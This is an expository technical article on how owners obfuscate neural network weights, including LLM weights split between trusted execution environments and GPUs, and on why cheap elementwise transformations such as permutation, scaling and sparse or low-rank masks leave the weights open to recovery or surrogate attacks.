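# Obfuscating neural network weights against theft, and why elementwise transformations leak them

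## Why owners hide the weights of models they hand out

Weight obfuscation is a way to give people a working neural network without giving them its weights, the numbers learned in training that determine what the network computes. The owner transforms the weights, or withholds some of them, so that someone else's computer can run the model and get the right answers while the original values stay secret. Recent work mostly concerns large language models (LLMs), but much of the older evidence about theft comes from the far smaller models inside phone apps.

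Owners usually give people access to a model through an API or an open release, and both have drawbacks. With an API, users send requests to the owner's servers, so the weights stay private but users have to share their data. With an open release, users download the weights and run the model on their own machines, which keeps their data with them but means the owner gives up control over what they do with the model. *Taylor Unswift* (Wang, Chuang and colleagues, 2024) describes this as a dilemma between ownership and open access, and proposes a scheme called TaylorMLP to resolve it. *Towards Provable (In)Secure Model Weight Release Schemes* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) starts from the same dilemma but attacks TaylorMLP.

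Owners can lose money if their weights are stolen, since training can cost millions of dollars and a licence only helps if somebody enforces it. They also worry about misuse. Anyone who has the weights can fine-tune the model (continue training it on new data), and Yang and colleagues cite surveys documenting that a little poisoned data can remove a model's safety measures. Sun, Sun and colleagues (2020) add in *Mind Your Weight(s)* that attackers can more easily find inputs that fool a phone app's model once it leaks, which matters when the model does face recognition.

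### The arithmetic underneath

Most of a language model's weights sit in linear layers, and a linear layer is a matrix multiplication. If the input is a row of numbers x and the weights are a matrix W, the output is xW. For example, if x = (1, 2) and the two columns of W are (3, 0) and (1, 4), the first output is 1·3 + 2·0 = 3 and the second is 1·1 + 2·4 = 9. Each column of W therefore holds all the weights of one output neuron. This convention varies across the literature, and the TaylorMLP formulas put an output neuron's weights in a row.

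A transformer, the architecture behind current LLMs, stacks blocks that each contain an attention layer and an MLP (multilayer perceptron). The MLP block is where much of this subject plays out. In its plain form it computes

y = Act(xV + b)W + c

The first matrix, V, expands the input into a longer list of hidden units, and b shifts each of them. The activation Act, a fixed nonlinear function, then transforms each unit separately. W returns the list to its original length, and c shifts the result. In Llama-3-8B, one of the models Wang and colleagues tested, the input has 4,096 numbers and the hidden layer has 14,336, so W alone has nearly 59 million entries, and the model has 32 such layers. Each hidden unit corresponds to a column of V (its incoming weights), an entry of b, and a row of W (its outgoing weights).

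Llama and many other recent models use a gated variant, which adds a second expanding matrix U and computes y = (Act(xV) ⊙ xU)W, where ⊙ means multiplying two lists entry by entry. Each hidden unit corresponds to a column of V, a column of U and a row of W. The activation still acts on one number at a time.

An operation with that last property is called elementwise. ReLU, the simplest common activation, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged, so it turns (−2, 0.5, 3) into (0, 0.5, 3). Changing the −2 to 7 would change only the first output. Multiplying the three numbers by secret factors 2, 10 and −1 is also elementwise, and gives (−4, 5, −3). Someone who discovers that the second factor is 10 can recover the 0.5 without knowing anything about the other two numbers. Replacing the first number with the sum of all three, 1.5, is not elementwise, and someone who sees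 the 1.5 has one equation in three unknowns. The term also covers operations that treat each hidden unit separately, such as multiplying all of a unit's incoming weights by one factor, because these never combine one unit's weights with another's.

### Why not just encrypt the file?

Encrypting a model in storage (encryption at rest) protects it from someone who copies the file without having the key, but does much less against the person who holds the device. An ordinary processor cannot multiply by an encrypted matrix, so the app has to decrypt the weights before using them, which leaves them unencrypted in memory.

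Sun and colleagues collected 46,753 Android apps from American and Chinese markets and found 1,468 that ran machine-learning models on the phone. Of these, 602 (41 percent) did not encrypt their models. For the rest, the team ran the apps, searched memory for the decrypted model, and reported success in 66 percent of cases. A few developers had encrypted the model file several times, or encrypted the code as well, but the decrypted model still appeared in memory. Because apps share models, 18 distinct extracted models affected 347 apps. The team deliberately used simple tools, so a determined thief could probably extract more.

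Those numbers are six years old, but newer ones do not suggest that the problem has gone away. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (2026), a systematic review, cites an analysis that extracted 16,500 models from more than 200,000 Android apps. *Harvesting Apple's Orchard* (Agyemang, Asante et al., 2026) examined 1,137 model files and bundles from Apple's operating systems and found that 368 exposed their parameters in plaintext. Its test for plaintext is lenient, since 43 of the 281 raw weight files it counts passed only on samples that did not vary at all. The models are also small ones for tasks like sorting text messages, and Apple may never have thought most of them worth hiding. The finding shows how vendors ship models today, but it is weak evidence about LLMs.

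Homomorphic encryption and secure multiparty computation are cryptographic methods for computing on encrypted numbers without decrypting them. Yang and colleagues report that these methods add orders of magnitude of overhead to ordinary inference (running a trained model), which makes them too slow for real-time use of an LLM. Obfuscation aims for less overhead by keeping altered weights in memory that can be used without first recovering the originals.

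Watermarking and fingerprinting can help an owner show that a suspect model is a copy, but they don't stop a thief from copying the model or using the copy. A watermark is a hidden signal that the owner plants in a model's weights or outputs, and a fingerprint is a characteristic pattern of responses that the owner can test for. Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of AI security on mobile devices, describe a tool called THEMIS that successfully watermarked 327 of 403 apps from Google Play. They warn that converting a stolen model to another software framework, or putting code between it and its users, may disrupt the responses that the owner needs for proof.

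### Who holds which secret

Obfuscation schemes work in one of two settings, and they differ in where the secret lives while the model runs.

In a standalone release, everything needed to run the model is on the user's machine, where the user can access it. TaylorMLP is the main example. The owner replaces b, W and c with a longer list of numbers derived from them, publishes that list together with V, and keeps the originals private. TaylorMLP uses no key, and Yang and colleagues, who describe release schemes in cryptographic terms, note that its key-generation step is empty. The only protection for W is the difficulty of recovering it from the published numbers.

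Besides hiding the weights, TaylorMLP deliberately makes the released model generate text several times more slowly than the original. A user can try the release on private data without sending anything to the developer, judge its quality, and then ask for the original weights if they want to run the model at scale. Wang and colleagues also expected the release to block LoRA, a popular fine-tuning method that needs the original weights.

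In the other setting, the device has a trusted execution environment (TEE), an isolated area of a processor that the device's owner cannot read, such as Intel SGX or Arm TrustZone. Obfuscation would be unnecessary if the whole model ran inside the TEE. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (2026) calls this impractical for a state-of-the-art LLM because TEEs have limited memory and speed, but that depends on the model and the chip. Huang and colleagues report that TZ-LLM keeps an LLM's parameters inside TrustZone on a mobile device by also protecting the neural accelerator, which makes the wait for the first token 5 to 28 percent longer and adds under 5 percent to the time for later ones. Some recent data-centre GPUs also have protected modes. But when the fast processor is untrusted and the trusted one is slow, the work has to be split between them.

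*Game of Arrows* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) describes TEE-shielded releases, which usually send the heavy layers to an untrusted GPU and keep the light ones in the TEE. *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) sets out the procedure for one linear layer. The TEE uses a secret key to transform W into an obfuscated matrix W′, which it passes to the GPU. The GPU multiplies the input by W′ and returns the product, which the TEE corrects to equal xW. In the small example above, the TEE might multiply the first column of W by a secret 5. The GPU then returns (15, 9), and the TEE divides the 15 by 5 to get the correct (3, 9).

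The device's owner can see the input that the GPU receives, the matrix W′ and the raw product, but not W, the key or the corrected result. Many of these schemes change the key every few rounds to limit how long an attacker can study one obfuscated copy of W, but each change also gives the attacker another copy, which Zhou and colleagues call a view. They also stress that the correction has to take far less computation than the original multiplication, since otherwise using the GPU saves no work. This pushes designers towards simple transformations, and rescaling a column is one of the simplest.

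In the standalone setting, a plain copy of the release is a working model, though perhaps a slow one, and obfuscation doesn't stop people from passing it around. In the other setting, a copy of the GPU's matrices without the TEE should give wrong answers, so an attacker has to do more work before it is useful.

The hidden parts of a model, wherever they are, must still combine into the original function every time an authorised user runs it. Huang and colleagues think this limits how robust any obfuscation can be, because running the model exposes material that an attacker can use to try to reconstruct it. Their argument is a good reason to suspect such a limit, but it doesn't prove one. How much a released model reveals depends on the transformation used to hide its weights.

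### What an attacker wants, and has to work with

The most ambitious goal is exact recovery of the original weights, up to a small numerical error. Yang and colleagues, for instance, count a weight as recovered when it is within 1 percent of the true value. A thief with a commercial motive may need only a surrogate model, one that performs about as well as the protected model whether or not its weights are the same. Zhou and colleagues assume this goal and call an attack successful if the surrogate's accuracy on a classification task comes within five percentage points of the original's. Other attackers may only want to remove a delay that the owner built in, or to fine-tune the model for a purpose that the owner forbids.

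Every attacker has the released files and can query the model without limit on their own machine, whereas an API provider can limit a customer's queries or cut the customer off. The attacker can record the model's outputs and train another model to imitate them. In the TEE-shielded setting, Zhou and colleagues assume the attacker can also record everything that passes between the TEE and the GPU, across any number of key changes, but they exclude attacks on the TEE hardware. They also assume the attacker has a small amount of labelled task data, typically less than 1 percent of the original training set.

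The attacker's last resource is the public base model. Many owners fine-tune an openly available model on private data, and Zhou and colleagues assume that the attacker can identify that model with the same fingerprinting techniques that owners use to catch thieves. The protected weights remain correlated with the public ones, so the attacker starts with a rough estimate of the original weights. Someone with the base model and a little task data could also train a passable surrogate without looking at the obfuscated weights. That surrogate is the black-box baseline, and an attack that uses the obfuscated weights is evidence against a scheme only to the extent that it produces a better one.

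Some attacks need less than this. In the weight-recovery game that Yang and colleagues define, the attacker has only the released weights and any public key, with no training data or base model. A scheme that fails in this game therefore fails against an attacker with rather few resources.

Stopping exact recovery of the weights does not stop everything else an owner wants to prevent. Suppose an owner publishes a standalone release that runs eight times slower than the original. An attacker can quantize it, which means storing its numbers with fewer bits, say 8 instead of 16. On suitable hardware the quantized release runs faster, so the owner loses part of the intended delay even though the attacker has not learned a single original weight. Yang and colleagues give quantization as their example of this gap, but they don't measure how much speed an attacker would gain against TaylorMLP. If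 an attacker can easily recover the original weights, however, the owner's other goals fail too, because the attacker can run the model at full speed and fine-tune it at will.

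## The main ways of transforming or hiding weights

Most published schemes differ in how the owner changes the weights and where that change is undone. An owner can shuffle the weights, rescale them, add noise to them, blend them with one another, replace them with different numbers that lead to the same answers, or withhold some of them. A trusted execution environment (TEE) can undo the change after each multiplication, and a specially made chip can undo it internally. In a cryptographic protocol, the change carries through to the final answer, where whoever holds the key removes it. In a standalone release, nobody undoes the change, because the released weights have to give the right outputs by themselves.

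Most of the literature concerns TEEs, where the undoing has to be both exact and cheap.

### Correctness and cost

Let X be the input to a linear layer, with one row for each of m tokens (the word fragments that a language model processes), and let W be an n×n weight matrix. Zhou and colleagues describe a scheme as a pair of operations. O turns W into the obfuscated matrix O(W) that the GPU receives, and R turns the GPU's product into the one the model needs. The pair is correct if

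R(X · O(W)) = XW

for every input X and every weight matrix W. The equation demands exact equality, so a scheme that satisfies it costs the model no accuracy beyond rounding errors.

The other condition limits the TEE's work, both in preparing O(W) and in correcting the result. Together, O and R must take far fewer than the mn² multiplications needed to compute XW.

The amount of computation O takes matters because many schemes change their keys. W has n² entries, so rewriting all of it under a new key takes roughly n² operations. When the model processes a long prompt, that is small compared with the mn² operations needed to compute XW. But when the model generates text one token at a time, m is 1, and changing the key for every token would take the TEE about as many operations as computing XW. This is presumably one reason schemes change keys every few rounds instead of at every step.

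Zhou and colleagues also require a scheme to resist an attacker trying to build a surrogate model. A few lines of algebra are enough to check correctness and computational overhead, but establishing resistance would require ruling out every efficient attack. In practice, designers have mostly tested the attacks they could think of.

### The mask that hides W well, and its price

Suppose the TEE draws a fresh random number for every entry of W and adds it. The GPU receives W + N, where N is the matrix of random numbers, and returns

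X(W + N) = XW + XN

The TEE has N, so it subtracts XN to get XW. If the random numbers in N are much larger than the weights, one copy of W + N reveals very little about W.

The TEE still has to compute XN. N is as big as W and has no pattern that would allow a shortcut, so this takes mn² multiplications, exactly as many as XW. In the Llama-3-8B example, the TEE would have to do nearly 59 million multiplications per token for the second matrix of a single MLP block, with or without the GPU's help. Zhou and colleagues call the construction self-defeating, and almost every other method in this field is designed to provide some of its protection with less computation.

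The TEE can't compute XN ahead of time either, because X isn't known until the user submits an input. Precomputation does work for hiding inputs. *Slalom* (2018), an early system that splits the work between a TEE and a GPU, adds a random mask M to the input. The GPU returns (X + M)W = XW + MW. The correction MW depends only on the mask and the fixed weights, so Slalom computes it in advance, stores it encrypted outside the TEE and loads it when needed. This protects the user's data from the GPU, but not the weights.

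Each *Slalom* mask is only safe to use once, so the supply of prepared corrections runs out. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* measured the delay when the TEE computes each new correction on the spot. With Llama-3-8B, a 128-token prompt, an Intel SGX processor as the TEE, and masking applied to the input of one matrix per layer, the first token took 187 seconds. It took 3.61 seconds when the TEE instead built its masks by combining a small stock of prepared ones.

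Those masks hid inputs rather than weights, but correcting for them takes a full multiplication of the same size as a dense mask on that matrix would require. The 187 seconds are therefore a fair indication of how long dense masking takes on such a processor. The TEE code ran on a single thread, so a better implementation would probably narrow the gap.

The matrix is also too large for Arm TrustZone, the usual TEE on phones. It takes up 224 MB in the number format the protocol needs, while the same paper puts TrustZone's available memory at 16 to 64 MB. Ten prepared masks and their corrections need only about 0.7 MB per layer. The scheme saves memory by reusing these ten masks, but the reuse also makes it breakable.

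Another approach is to do part of the correction on the GPU. ShadowNet, a system for image models, uses a dense mask but exposes part of the information about it to the GPU. Zhou and colleagues point out that the attacker also gets that information.

### Four cheap substitutes

The faster alternatives all restrict the randomness to a pattern that makes the correction quick. The earlier example is enough to show how they work. In it, x = (1, 2), W has the columns (3, 0) and (1, 4), and the correct output is (3, 9).

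In a column permutation, the released matrix is WΠ, where Π is a permutation matrix that reorders the columns of W. With the two columns swapped, the GPU returns (9, 3) and the TEE swaps the numbers back, which requires copying but no arithmetic.

Column scaling multiplies each column of the weight matrix W by its own secret non-zero factor. The released matrix is WD, where D is the diagonal matrix of these factors. The TEE recovers the original outputs by dividing each one by its column's factor, which takes mn divisions for m tokens and n columns.

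With a sparse mask, the released weights are W + S, where nearly all entries of S are zero. Suppose S adds 7 to the bottom entry of the first column, which turns (3, 0) into (3, 7). The GPU returns (17, 9). The 7 was multiplied by the input's 2, so the TEE subtracts 14 from the first output. This correction takes one multiplication per token for each non-zero entry of S.

A low-rank mask changes every entry of W but takes little compute to correct. The released matrix is W + ABᵀ, where A and B are tall, thin matrices with r columns each. With r = 1, A and B are single columns, say (1, 2) and (5, −1). Their product ABᵀ has the columns (5, 10) and (−1, −2), and adding it to W gives the columns (8, 10) and (0, 2). For the input (1, 2), the GPU returns (28, 4). The TEE multiplies the input by A to get 1·1 + 2·2 = 5, multiplies that number by B to get (25, −5), and subtracts this from the GPU's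 answer to get (3, 9). The correction takes little compute because both columns of the mask are multiples of A, which also makes the mask far less random than it looks.

The table gives the TEE's arithmetic for one token and a matrix with n = 4,096. Computing XW takes about 16.8 million multiplications at this size. Y is the product the GPU returns.

| Operation | Released matrix | Correction in the TEE | Multiplications or divisions per token |
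|---|---|---|---|
| Column permutation | WΠ | YΠ⁻¹ | none, only copying |
| Column scaling | WD | YD⁻¹ | 4,096 |
| Low-rank mask, r = 4 | W + ABᵀ | Y − (XA)Bᵀ | about 33,000 |
| Sparse mask, 1% of entries | W + S | Y − XS | about 168,000 |
| Dense mask | W + N | Y − XN | about 16.8 million |

A sparse mask on a fixed percentage of the entries saves a constant factor, here 100, at any matrix size, while the saving from scaling and low-rank masks grows with n.

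Operation counts understate how much time these methods take. Zhou and colleagues timed a prototype on one 768×768 layer of BERT-Base, a small language model, with 768 tokens of input. Undoing a scaling took 0.87 milliseconds, a permutation 4.12, a sparse mask 7.43 and a rank-4 mask 9.51. The multiplication itself took about 0.24 milliseconds on the GPU. Permutation is slower than scaling, even though it involves no arithmetic, because moving data inside a TEE also takes time.

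Moving data between the TEE and the GPU takes even more time. The prototype took 923 milliseconds to run one self-attention block and one feed-forward block under a scheme called ArrowCloak. The GPU's computation took about 6 milliseconds, while transfers and corrections took 92 percent of the total. The TEE side ran Python, so a production system should be much faster. The timings leave out how long the TEE would have taken to do everything alone, so they can be used to compare the operations with one another but not to work out how much time outsourcing saves.

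### Which schemes use which operation

Zhou and colleagues examined seven published schemes and found that each one changes weight matrices using only these four operations.

*TransLinkGuard* (2024) uses a different secret permutation for each layer of a transformer, and the TEE reorders the data as it passes between layers. SOTER multiplies all the weights in a layer by one secret number, which is the simplest case of scaling. TSQP also scales the weights, but it first trains a model whose weights differ from the original's.

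NNSplitter and Magnitude both use sparse masks. *MirageNet* (Zheng, Li and Ding, 2026) reports that NNSplitter uses reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, to find the weights that matter most, and replaces about 0.002 percent of all weights with random values. Magnitude replaces the largest weights, about 1 percent of the total. Both could equally count as schemes that withhold weights, because replacing a weight and having the TEE correct for the change amounts to keeping that weight in the TEE.

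| Scheme | Year | Operation | Released matrix | Keys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransLinkGuard | 2024 | permutation | WΠ | fixed |
| SOTER | 2022 | scaling | WD, all factors in a layer equal | changing |
| TSQP | 2025 | scaling | WD, after retraining W | fixed |
| NNSplitter | 2023 | sparse mask | W + S, about 0.002% of entries | fixed |
| Magnitude | 2022 | sparse mask | W + S, about 1% of entries | fixed |
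| LoRO | 2025 | low-rank mask | W + ABᵀ | changing |
| ArrowCloak | 2025 | scaling, low-rank mask and permutation | (W + L)DΠ | changing |

The table only shows what happens to the matrices, but several schemes also do other things. TransLinkGuard masks some of the inputs it sends to the GPU. SOTER, as configured in the tests in *No Privacy Left Outside* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2023), keeps a randomly chosen 20 percent of the layers inside the TEE.

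ArrowCloak is the only scheme of the seven that combines several operations, and Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure*, set out its steps. The TEE first forms a secret vector v by adding up the columns of W with random coefficients. It then replaces each column wᵢ with

pᵢwᵢ + qᵢv

where pᵢ and qᵢ are secret numbers chosen for that column, and finally shuffles the columns. Scaling alone would leave each column pointing in its original direction, and adding a multiple of v turns it away. To correct the GPU's product, the TEE has to compute Xv once, and the rest is scaling, copying and subtraction.

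Because v is made from W's own columns, every column that ArrowCloak releases is a mixture of all the original ones. But ArrowCloak mixes the same vector, v, into every column, so the total addition still has rank one.

### Every cheap combination reduces to one formula

Since the four operations are cheap, a designer can stack several of them. In September 2026 Zhou and colleagues proved that stacking does not lead to anything new. However many of the operations someone applies, and in whatever order, the released matrix has the form

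(W + S + L)DΠ

where S is sparse, L has low rank, D is diagonal with no zeros on the diagonal, and Π is a permutation. The only proviso is that the stack as a whole stays cheap.

Their proof takes an arbitrary sequence of operations and rewrites it bit by bit. Consider a designer who scales the columns of W, adds a low-rank mask, shuffles the columns, adds a sparse mask, and then scales again. The GPU receives

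((WD₁ + L₁)Π₁ + S₁)D₂

Multiplying out the brackets gives WD₁Π₁D₂ + L₁Π₁D₂ + S₁D₂. Shuffling and rescaling columns can't raise a matrix's rank, so L₁Π₁D₂ is still a low-rank mask. S₁D₂ is still sparse because rescaling leaves zeros unchanged.

The product D₁Π₁D₂ simplifies to one scaling followed by one shuffle, because shuffling and then scaling gives the same result as scaling by suitably reordered factors and then shuffling. For example, swapping two columns and then multiplying the new first column by 5 is the same as multiplying the old second column by 5 and then swapping. The second scaling, D₂, can therefore move in front of the shuffle, with its factors reordered, and merge with D₁ into a single diagonal matrix D. Several shuffles would merge into one in the same way.

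This leaves WDΠ₁ + L′ + S′, where L′ and S′ are the rewritten masks. If the designer had used more masks, those of the same kind would add up, because the rank of a sum is at most the sum of the ranks, and the number of non-zero entries is bounded in the same way.

The last step moves the masks inside the bracket. The inverse of scaling and then shuffling only shuffles and scales, so applying it to L′ gives a low-rank matrix L, and applying it to S′ gives a sparse matrix S. The released matrix therefore equals (W + S + L)DΠ₁. The designer's five operations reduce to one sparse mask, one low-rank mask, one scaling and one shuffle.

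Without the limit on computation, the formula would also include the dense mask described earlier, which works well but takes a lot of computation, because adding enough low-rank masks eventually produces a dense one. Each extra rank means more work for the TEE, so a stack that stays within the limit can only reach a low total rank.

The four operations here only add matrices or multiply by them, so repeated rounds merge into one. This may surprise people who know some cryptography, since ciphers such as AES get their strength from repeating simple rounds. AES rounds don't merge because each includes a nonlinear step.

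ArrowCloak fits the formula. If D is the diagonal matrix of the factors pᵢ and q is the column vector of the coefficients qᵢ, the released matrix is (WD + vqᵀ)Π, which equals (W + vqᵀD⁻¹)DΠ.

The formula also applies to schemes whose designers describe them in quite different terms. Zheng and colleagues present a scheme called ConvShatter for image models, whose layers consist of small grids of weights called kernels. It splits each kernel into a remainder and a combination of shared random kernels, then adds decoys and shuffles everything. In their algorithm, though, the coefficients of that combination are the same for every kernel in a layer, so the same grid comes off each one. With each kernel written as a column, this is a rank-one mask. (The paper is an unfinished draft, with a placeholder in the abstract where the precise speed gain should be.)

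Zhou and colleagues call their formula the security boundary of the four operations and describe it as the most secure scheme that the operations can produce. The algebra shows only that every lightweight stack is a special case of the formula. Unprotected W is also a special case, and a poor choice of secrets gives a weak scheme. They also give a theorem that a stack is no easier to attack than its parts, but it assumes that an attacker who sees one part's output could simulate the output of the whole stack.

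The formula is probably more useful to attackers than to designers, because an attack that works on the general form works on every scheme in the family. Zhou and colleagues built such an attack and obtained surrogate models almost as accurate as the protected ones.

The theorem covers only operations on one side of a matrix. A scheme that transforms rows and columns together must also transform the input. Zhou and colleagues treat this as a new operation and use it in their own defence.

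### Families outside the formula

TaylorMLP replaces an MLP's weights with the coefficients of a Taylor series, which approximates a function by a sum of powers. It publishes these coefficients, and a user's machine can compute the MLP's output from them. This needs no correction step, so the limit on the TEE's work doesn't apply.

Mixing makes each released column a combination of several original columns, whereas permutation and scaling only change a column's position or length. GroupCover blends groups of weight vectors by matrix multiplication. In general, the owner releases WM for some secret matrix M, and the TEE multiplies the GPU's product by M⁻¹. If M⁻¹ is dense, this takes mn² multiplications, which is a similar problem to the one with the dense mask. Liu and colleagues say that lightweight schemes avoid dense secret transformations because of this computation.

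Zhou and colleagues therefore propose mixing only a few columns at a time (two in their experiments), so that M and M⁻¹ are both nearly all zeros. Undoing the mixing took 11.61 milliseconds in their BERT test, slightly longer than undoing a rank-4 mask.

Withholding keeps part of the computation in the TEE permanently. The simplest versions keep whole layers there. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, the TEE held only the final classification layer under a scheme called DarkneTZ, and the first four layers under another called Serdab. *SLIP* (2024) instead splits each matrix into two parts and keeps the part with the most valuable information on a secure machine, while a cheaper, exposed machine does most of the arithmetic.

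In TEESlice, designed by Zhang and colleagues, the owner decides which parts to hide before training on private data. An unmodified public model runs on the GPU, and the owner trains small private additions that never leave the TEE. In other designs, the owner trains the model first and then decides which parts to hide, but by then the private data may have influenced all of them.

A scheme can also add layers to the network instead of altering its matrices. *Phantom* (Bai, Chowdhuryy and colleagues, 2025) uses reinforcement learning to choose lightweight extra layers that ruin the model's accuracy for unauthorised users. It reports accuracy of about 10 percent on CIFAR-10, an image test with ten categories, which is no better than guessing. Near-random accuracy is necessary for such a scheme but is weak evidence that the weights are safe. In the experiments of Zhou and colleagues, the obfuscated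 models also performed badly when used as they were, but the same released weights still gave accurate surrogates once an attacker had undone the obfuscation. *Phantom* also reports a more relevant result, an average success rate of 6.99 percent for model-stealing attacks, though that depends on how well the attacks suited the scheme.

Hardware locking puts the secret in the chip. Yang and colleagues cite a 2021 example by Goldstein and colleagues, in which the designer embeds the network in a locked circuit that works correctly only in a specific configuration. A user who copies the weights but runs them elsewhere should get a useless model. The TEE schemes above use an ordinary, unmodified GPU and never give it any secrets, whereas hardware locking requires a special processor. It therefore suits a company that makes its own devices better than one that wants to release a model for hardware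 people already have.

### What cryptographic inference costs

Secure multiparty computation and homomorphic encryption offer the same kind of protection as the dense mask, have security proofs under standard assumptions, and don't need a TEE.

In multiparty computation, two or more machines each hold a random-looking share of every secret number. A weight of 7 might be split into 52 on one machine and −45 on another. To multiply it by a public input of 3, each machine multiplies its own share, and the results, 156 and −135, add up to 21. If the input is secret too, the machines have to exchange messages to multiply them. Activations and comparisons are harder still, because applying ReLU to 52 and −45 separately and adding the results gives 52 instead of 7.

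Homomorphic encryption lets one machine compute on encrypted numbers without exchanging messages with other machines during the computation. It works well for additions and multiplications but badly for most activation functions, so some systems use it for the matrix multiplications and use multiparty computation for the activations.

Neither homomorphic encryption nor multiparty computation lets the owner release a model that users can run on their own. When the weights are homomorphically encrypted, the user gets an encrypted answer that somebody with the secret key has to decrypt. In multiparty computation, a machine that the user does not control has to take part in every run.

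When Yang and colleagues put the overhead at orders of magnitude, they have three such systems in mind: BOLT, BumbleBee and PUMA.

More precise numbers exist for protocols in which one trusted GPU hands work to untrusted ones. *Maverick* (2026) includes a test of MOSAIC, a July 2026 scheme that gives masked weights to the untrusted GPUs. The masked weights took up about 290 GB, so the test needed three untrusted Nvidia H200 data-centre GPUs alongside the trusted one. For each generated token, the untrusted GPUs took 479 milliseconds and the trusted GPU took 43, about half a second in total. Maverick's own protocol took 22 milliseconds on one untrusted GPU and 19 to 27 on the trusted one.

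That comparison favours Maverick because its times exclude preparing the masks, while MOSAIC's include it. The two protocols also offer different guarantees. MOSAIC takes half a second per token, which is slow for a chatbot but usable for some purposes. It also needs four data-centre GPUs, so it can't run on phones or laptops.

The remaining option is to leave the weights as they are and run the whole model inside a TEE. Zhang and colleagues put the slowdown at up to 50 times, but they take that figure from *Slalom* (2018), which predates TEEs on GPUs. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) tested Llama 2 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters in current TEEs, on both CPUs and a GPU, and concluded that TEEs are the only pragmatic protection for LLM inference at present. It studied cloud deployment, where the operator can choose servers with the right hardware. An owner who releases a model for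 other people's devices usually can't choose the hardware, and is limited to transformations that the TEE on those devices can undo with little computation.

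## What an elementwise activation allows a scheme to change

A standalone release has no TEE to undo a transformation, so the model's own weights must undo it. If the owner changes one matrix, the next must cancel the change, and inside an MLP block the activation comes between the two.

Let z = xV + b be the list of numbers that enters the activation, and suppose the owner multiplies V and b by a secret invertible matrix A. The activation then receives zA. The block still gives the right output if some matrix B satisfies

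Act(zA) = Act(z)B

for every z, because the owner can then release B⁻¹W in place of W, and B and B⁻¹ cancel. Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, worked out which matrices A have such a partner B. They write the matrices on the left, as σ(Az) = Bσ(z), which makes no difference to the answer.

### Why mixing fails

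Suppose a block has two ReLU units and the owner wants one released unit to receive z₁ + z₂. For the next layer to cancel this, there must be fixed numbers p and q such that

ReLU(z₁ + z₂) = p·ReLU(z₁) + q·ReLU(z₂)

Setting z to (1, 0) gives p = 1, and setting it to (0, 1) gives q = 1. But for z = (1, −1), the left side is 0 and the right side is 1, so no such p and q exist.

Godfrey and colleagues prove the general case by looking at slopes. Say a released unit receives the combination a₁z₁ + … + aₙzₙ. The condition for that unit is

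Act(a₁z₁ + … + aₙzₙ) = b₁Act(z₁) + … + bₙAct(zₙ)

Differentiating both sides with respect to z₁ gives

a₁Act′(a₁z₁ + … + aₙzₙ) = b₁Act′(z₁)

Suppose a₁ and a₂ are both non-zero. If z₂ varies while z₁ stays fixed, the right side doesn't change, but the number inside the brackets on the left takes every possible value. The activation would then have the same slope everywhere, so it would be a straight line. With a nonlinear activation, each released unit can therefore use only one of the original z's, and because A is invertible, no two released units can use the same one. This means A can only reorder the hidden units and multiply each by a number.

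The proof requires an activation that is neither constant nor linear and is differentiable except at a few points. All the common elementwise activations meet these conditions.

The activation also limits which multipliers the owner can use. If the owner multiplies a unit's pre-activation z by a, there must be a number b such that Act(az) = b·Act(z) for every z. With ReLU, any positive a works, with b = a. No negative a works, because at z = −1 the left side is positive and the right side is 0.

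GELU, a smoothed version of ReLU, allows no rescaling. GELU(z) is z·Φ(z), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. The condition requires Φ(az)/Φ(z) to be the same for every z. The ratio is 1 at z = 0, so it must be 1 everywhere, and therefore a must be 1. The same argument works for SiLU, the activation in Llama, with the logistic function in place of Φ. In an ungated block with GELU or SiLU, a scheme can therefore only reorder the hidden units.

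For tanh, Act(az) levels off at 1 and −1 for any non-zero a, while b·Act(z) levels off at b and −b. The two can be equal for every z only if b is 1 or −1, which means a must also be 1 or −1. Since tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), the owner can flip a unit's sign on both sides of the activation. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025), a survey of such transformations, lists this sign flip alongside reordering.

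An owner might accept small errors and rescale GELU units anyway, since GELU resembles ReLU away from zero. Godfrey and colleagues estimated that, for normally distributed inputs, the error approaches 0.127 times the scaling factor when the factor is large. This is about a fifth of the typical size of the correct output, which is a large error to add at every layer.

They also tested whether later layers could learn to compensate for a change that the activation doesn't allow. They trained a five-layer image network to about 87 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10, transformed the weights of one layer, froze the network up to that point, and trained the rest for another 50 passes through the data. The network lost much less accuracy after a random reordering with positive scalings than after a random rotation, which mixes the units.

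### A two-unit example

Here is a block with two inputs, two ReLU units and one output:

y = 2·ReLU(3x₁ + 4x₂ − 1) + 5·ReLU(x₁ + 2)

The owner multiplies the incoming weights and bias of the (3, 4) unit by 10 and divides its outgoing weight by 10. For the other unit the factor is 0.5. Finally, the owner swaps the units and releases

y = 10·ReLU(0.5x₁ + 1) + 0.2·ReLU(30x₁ + 40x₂ − 10)

For the input (1, 2), the original computes 2·10 + 5·3 = 35 and the release computes 10·1.5 + 0.2·100 = 35. For the input (1, −1), the (3, 4) unit is off in both versions, and both give 15.

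Every weight and bias in the release differs from the one in the same place in the original model. But anyone can divide a unit's incoming weights by their length, and the following quantities are then almost entirely the same as in the original.

| Quantity | Original | Release |
|---|---|---|
| Directions of the incoming weights | (0.6, 0.8) and (1, 0) | (0.6, 0.8) and (1, 0) |
| Angle between the units | 53° | 53° |
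| Where the (3, 4) unit switches on | 3x₁ + 4x₂ = 1 | 30x₁ + 40x₂ = 10, the same line |
| Incoming length times outgoing weight | 10 and 5 | 10 and 5 |
| Incoming lengths | 5 and 1 | 50 and 0.5 |

Only the last row differs. The release hides the order of the units and how each unit's strength was divided between its incoming and outgoing weights, neither of which affects what the block computes.

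### Gated blocks

The gated block y = (Act(xV) ⊙ xU)W allows one more kind of rescaling. Because xU doesn't pass through an activation, a scheme can multiply column j of U by cⱼ and divide row j of W by cⱼ without changing V or the block's output. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) describes this rescaling for Llama-style blocks. A scheme still can't mix the columns of U, because each entry of xU has to be multiplied by the activation output of its own unit.

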